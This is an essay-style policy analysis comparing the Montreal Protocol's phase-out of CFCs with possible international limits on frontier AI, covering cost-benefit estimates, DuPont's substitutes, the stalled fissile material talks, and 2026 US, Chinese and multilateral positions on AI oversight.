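The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. He argues that the United States championed the first and rejected the second mainly because of what each would cost and bring at home. His main evidence is an estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from the time of the treaty, in billions of 1985 dollars:

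| | All members cut CFCs | The United States cuts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the United States | 3,575 | 1,373 |
| Costs to the United States | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 |

The benefits of controlling CFCs came from better health. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the effort to others.

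The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. The EPA forecast that the ozone layer would thin by 15.7% by 2050 without controls, by 10.4% if only the United States acted, and by 1.9% under the treaty. It forecast that by 2100, American action alone would reduce the loss only from 50% to 49%, because other countries would be making so much more of the gas.

The dollar figures are uncertain. Sunstein also gives a worldwide estimate, adapted from a Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits, less than a third of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. One reason is that the Canadian figures stop at 2060, while the EPA counted harm to Americans born well into the next century. But the EPA could have been wrong by a factor of ten and the benefits would still have exceeded the costs.

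A guest post on Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012) accuses Sunstein of rewriting history by reducing the story to cost-benefit analysis. The criticism is fair for the early years. American shoppers had cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and the government had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, long before anyone produced these cost-benefit estimates. But Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called a study by the president's economic advisers "a major break" in the Reagan administration's internal debate. The figures seem to have settled a dispute inside one government that was already half persuaded.

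Replying to Sunstein, the environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) argued that climate change results from a much broader set of activities than ozone loss, so its remedies have to be larger and reach deeper. This is closer to the narrowness explanation, but he and Sunstein can both be right, since the phase-out was cheap partly because it was narrow. Finding out which feature made the treaty work requires a case that had only one of them.

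### DuPont and the substitutes

The cost of giving up CFCs depended on what could replace them, and accounts differ on whether replacements existed in 1987. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from a Geneva foundation for science diplomacy, says they were close at hand. Parson says they were not ready. The record of DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, shows why both descriptions have some truth in them:

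| Date | What DuPont did |
|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Identified several replacements, all too toxic or too expensive |
| Early 1980s | Stopped funding the research when the pressure for regulation eased |
| September 1986 | Announced its support for limits on CFC production |
| 4 March 1988 | Told US senators that the evidence did not call for dramatic cuts |
| 24 March 1988 | Announced that it would stop making CFCs |
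| 1991 | Introduced its first refrigerants based on HFCs |
| End of 1994 | Was making eight blends for cars, shops and homes |

When governments signed the treaty, DuPont's chemists knew roughly which compounds would work, and the industry had conceded that it could develop them within five years, but the first HFC products were four years away. Most of this account comes from *There's Money in the Air* by Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), who interviewed DuPont officials. *Still Developing Environmentally Safer Refrigerants*, from ACHR News, gives the product dates, and the letter to the senators appears in *Du Pont*, a critical case study by the campaign group Greenpeace.

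DuPont also had little reason to defend the old business. After the American ban on CFC sprays, there were too many CFC factories, and inflation-adjusted prices had been flat for more than a decade. The replacements would sell for five to ten times as much, and they needed complex plants that few competitors could build. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

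Customers could bear the higher price because the gas made up a tiny part of the product's price. Suppose a $600 refrigerator contained $3 worth of CFC. A replacement gas costing ten times as much would add $27, or 4.5%, to the refrigerator's price.

DuPont's chairman said the company had simply followed the science, and its March 1988 announcement did come within days of a major scientific report. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in the new chemicals. DuPont also made its support conditional on the treaty's terms not giving European producers a competitive advantage.

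After the treaty, other companies joined the search for CFC substitutes. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a race that included Petroferm, a small Florida company working on a new solvent. Rather than wait for DuPont's replacement for CFC-113, electronics makers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning.

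This supports Parson's view that a credible rule can lower the cost of complying with it. It does not show that a rule can create a substitute from nothing, because DuPont had a list of candidates and ten years of knowledge about their faults before it changed sides.

### Persuasion, pressure and learning

A country's interests do not automatically become its policy. British officials resisted cuts for years, largely to protect the chemical company ICI, although British people also needed the ozone layer. Benedick's memoir, *Ozone Diplomacy*, gives much of the credit to the negotiations, the scientists who took part in them and early American leadership. Parson's history of the treaty attributes the 50% cut mainly to a group of activist American officials who held to an extreme position through months of opposition, and much of the later tightening to the treaty's expert panels.

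Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) reports that the chairs of these panels chose members freely, including engineers from industry, because much of the newest technical knowledge had not reached the scientific journals. Members did not represent their governments or employers, and they set out options without recommending a policy. An official who doubted a company's claim that it needed CFCs could therefore ask people who knew the trade.

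The economist Scott Barrett emphasizes that without the trade restrictions, producers could have moved their factories to countries outside the treaty, as DuPont itself warned. Poorer countries also received money and extra time to comply. The political scientist Frank Biermann told GESDA that it is still unclear whether these rewards or the trade penalties did more. Governments introduced them within a few years of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

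In their 2022 book *Fixing the Climate*, Charles Sabel and David Victor argue that governments could not have weighed known costs and benefits in 1987, because nobody knew how far or how fast industry could cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals. The treaty set a provisional goal, panels of producers and users worked through one application at a time, and governments allowed exemptions where no substitute worked yet. Companies that refused to help risked having the rules written without them. On this view, the treaty succeeded because it let people discover that the phase-out was cheap.

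Sabel and Victor explain the period after 1987 better than Sunstein does, since the treaty's members went from agreeing to a 50% cut to agreeing to a full phase-out in under three years. But their account depends on the world surviving early mistakes, so it suits AI licensing much better than MIRI's treaty.

### A narrow ban that stalled

If a treaty needed only a narrow, clearly defined activity to ban, governments would probably have agreed long ago to stop producing the material for nuclear weapons. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only specialised plants can make either in quantity. The UN General Assembly called in 1993 for a treaty ending their production for weapons, but governments have not agreed on one.

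The proposal does well on the early tests. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France have announced that they no longer produce material for them. International inspectors already monitor enrichment plants in countries without nuclear weapons, so they would know how to check declared plants in the others. They would have more trouble with hidden plants and with material that a navy said it needed for submarine reactors.

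The negotiations were to take place in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 countries in Geneva that decides by consensus. It agreed on a mandate in 1995, and a committee met for a few weeks in 1998. In 2009 members agreed to try again, but Pakistan blocked the work. By 2025 the conference had still not begun negotiating a text.

Pakistan objects because a ban on future production would make its disadvantage against India permanent, so it wants the treaty to cover existing stocks as well. It believes India has more material to draw on, and since 2008 India has been able to import uranium for its power stations, which leaves more of its own for bombs. The four countries that announced an end to production already had plenty of material, and they stopped without a treaty.

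The consensus rule is also partly to blame. The Montreal Protocol could take effect with eleven ratifications, whereas a single country can block negotiations in Geneva. Governments could negotiate elsewhere, as they did in 1997 for the ban on anti-personnel mines, but a treaty without India and Pakistan would mostly bind countries that had already stopped. The narrow target made this ban easy to draft but gave Pakistan no reason to want it.

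Agreements can also make some progress on a broad problem. The 1976 Barcelona Convention and its later additions cover dumping, oil spills and industrial waste in the Mediterranean, across many countries and industries. Peter Haas, a political scientist, told GESDA that pollution there had stayed roughly constant despite rapid growth along the coast. That is an achievement, though a much smaller one than the 99% cut in ozone-depleting chemicals.

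The fissile material talks are a warning for AI because they show that a limit can lock in a rival's lead. A freeze on chip production would leave the United States with far more computing power than China, much as a ban on producing fissile material would leave India ahead of Pakistan. A ceiling on the size of training runs would shrink the American lead if governments set it below the current frontier, since Chinese developers could catch up to it while American ones waited. China might accept the ceiling and refuse the freeze, although both are equally narrow.

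### What a limit on AI would cost

The EPA's $21 billion estimate of the American cost of the entire CFC phase-out is roughly $65 billion in today's money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. The phase-out's estimated cost is therefore about one month of the four companies' investment. The $725 billion figure is fairly reliable because listed companies have to answer to investors for such plans, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised theirs. But it includes data centres for ordinary cloud services.

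Revenue figures for the leading developers are weaker evidence. In September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, while reports in August had put it above $40 billion. In August Reuters reported, from one source, that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither company's figure is audited, and such figures are usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so they exceed what a fast-growing company has earned in the past year.

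None of these sums is what a limit would cost, because most current products would stay on sale and companies could spend the savings on something else. The main loss would be the benefits of later models, which are unknown. Investors would certainly react. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and a treaty that capped chip production would threaten its sales far more directly than a resignation does.

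Restricting frontier models would also hurt their makers more than the CFC phase-out hurt DuPont. CFCs earned DuPont only about 2% of its profits, whereas frontier models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. American consumers had begun to abandon CFC sprays before the government acted, while AI customers are buying more every month.

#### Applying Sunstein's test

A rough calculation shows what would have to be true for a limit to pay off for the United States in Sunstein's terms:

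fall in the yearly chance of catastrophe × loss from the catastrophe > yearly cost of the limit

American agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4.4 quadrillion. A limit that cost the country $1 trillion a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of that outcome by 1 in 4,400. Agencies designed the $13 million figure for small everyday risks, so this result is only a guide, but even a very expensive limit can be worthwhile if the danger is real.

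The dispute is therefore mostly about probability. As early as 1971, researchers estimated that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Many other experts think it is close to zero, and no measurement can yet show who is right.

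Acting alone is also less attractive for AI than it was for CFCs. The EPA expected American cuts alone to bring 38% of the treaty's benefits. If a Chinese company would build the same dangerous model a few months later, an American limit would mainly bring a short delay, and it could make things worse if the Chinese company were less careful. An American limit would help more if the most advanced models posed the greatest danger, since most of those are American. But a government that is unsure which of these is true has a much weaker case for going first than the United States had in 1987.

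### Which companies and governments are willing

The companies have moved further than most people expected. In July, their employees asked for the means to slow down together. In September, Amodei called for independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation in his first essay on pacing the frontier. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him within days.

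This resembles DuPont's change of position in 1986, when the market leader expected regulation and wanted its rivals bound by the same terms. Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and they advise environmentalists to look for companies that a rule would help. A developer that had already paid for strong safeguards would gain from a law that made its competitors pay too. Sacks would call that regulatory capture, but similar self-interest was part of how the ozone treaty came about.

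The companies' signed commitments are much weaker than their public statements. On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not limit AI training.

#### Washington and the twenty countries

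The American government has consistently refused international control. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump was still opposing "any form of globalist regulation" in November 2026, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's term for AI in general.)

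Other governments want more control of frontier models. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for it, with support from Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Singapore and others. They asked for compulsory tests before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible UN institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models crossed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding and names no thresholds. The statement also does not ask for a slowdown.

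The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign the twenty-country proposal for a global oversight body, according to Mesazhi's Albanian-language report *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global*. The Montreal Protocol had a similar group of willing countries in the early 1980s, but that group included the largest CFC producer. The twenty countries could set standards for their own markets, and companies might follow them to keep customers there. But they could not cap frontier AI training, because little of it happens in those countries.

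Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 10 November, also favours cooperation and says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

American voters' views on AI may be changing faster than their president's. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll on 3 November said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. However, voters angry about a local data centre's electricity use may not want a treaty. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety, and Representative Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

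#### The dialogue with China

After President Xi visited Washington in September, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech that the two governments could warn each other quickly about serious incidents and would exchange methods for testing models before release.

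As of 17 November, the U.S.-China AI talks had yet to take place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo suggests in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger an alert. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such events.

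Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, but no written statement from the meeting includes this. China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead and that the agreement did not affect the competition (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders want regulations on AI, but gives no detail of what they would regulate.

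This fits Sunstein's explanation quite well. The two governments have accepted commitments that cost them almost nothing, since neither wants a machine to start a war and both would like a warning. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. A warning channel could still matter later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts either, and two years later its members agreed on a treaty that did. But in those two years they learned of the ozone hole, and DuPont decided it could profit from a ban.

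### What could take the place of a substitute

Safer systems would be the closest equivalent to the new refrigerants. If a developer could build an equally capable model that its operators could reliably control, governments could ban the uncontrolled kind and customers would lose little. The extra cost might be modest, like the $27 on the refrigerator. Developers are now roughly where DuPont was before the late 1970s. Research is under way, but no one has shown that a candidate works at the frontier. A law that required proof of control before sale would reward the first company to build such a model. It might also stop sales for years if the problem proved very hard.

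A shared slowdown would compensate each state for giving up the lead it hopes for, and it would save developers the money they would have spent racing each other. DuPont had the same purpose when it insisted on equal terms for European producers. But unlike a new refrigerant, a slowdown works only while each side can trust the other to keep to it.

Chipmakers would also need to gain something from a treaty, because they would lose most from a cap. The October proposal for chips that can run approved models but cannot train new frontier ones would give Nvidia a product to sell, roughly as HCFCs gave DuPont a replacement for CFCs. But DuPont warned Congress in 1990 that even the prospect of further rules would discourage investment in HCFCs, and Congress restricted them that same year. A chipmaker would want a promise that its approved chips would stay legal, and governments could not safely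 give one while researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computing power.
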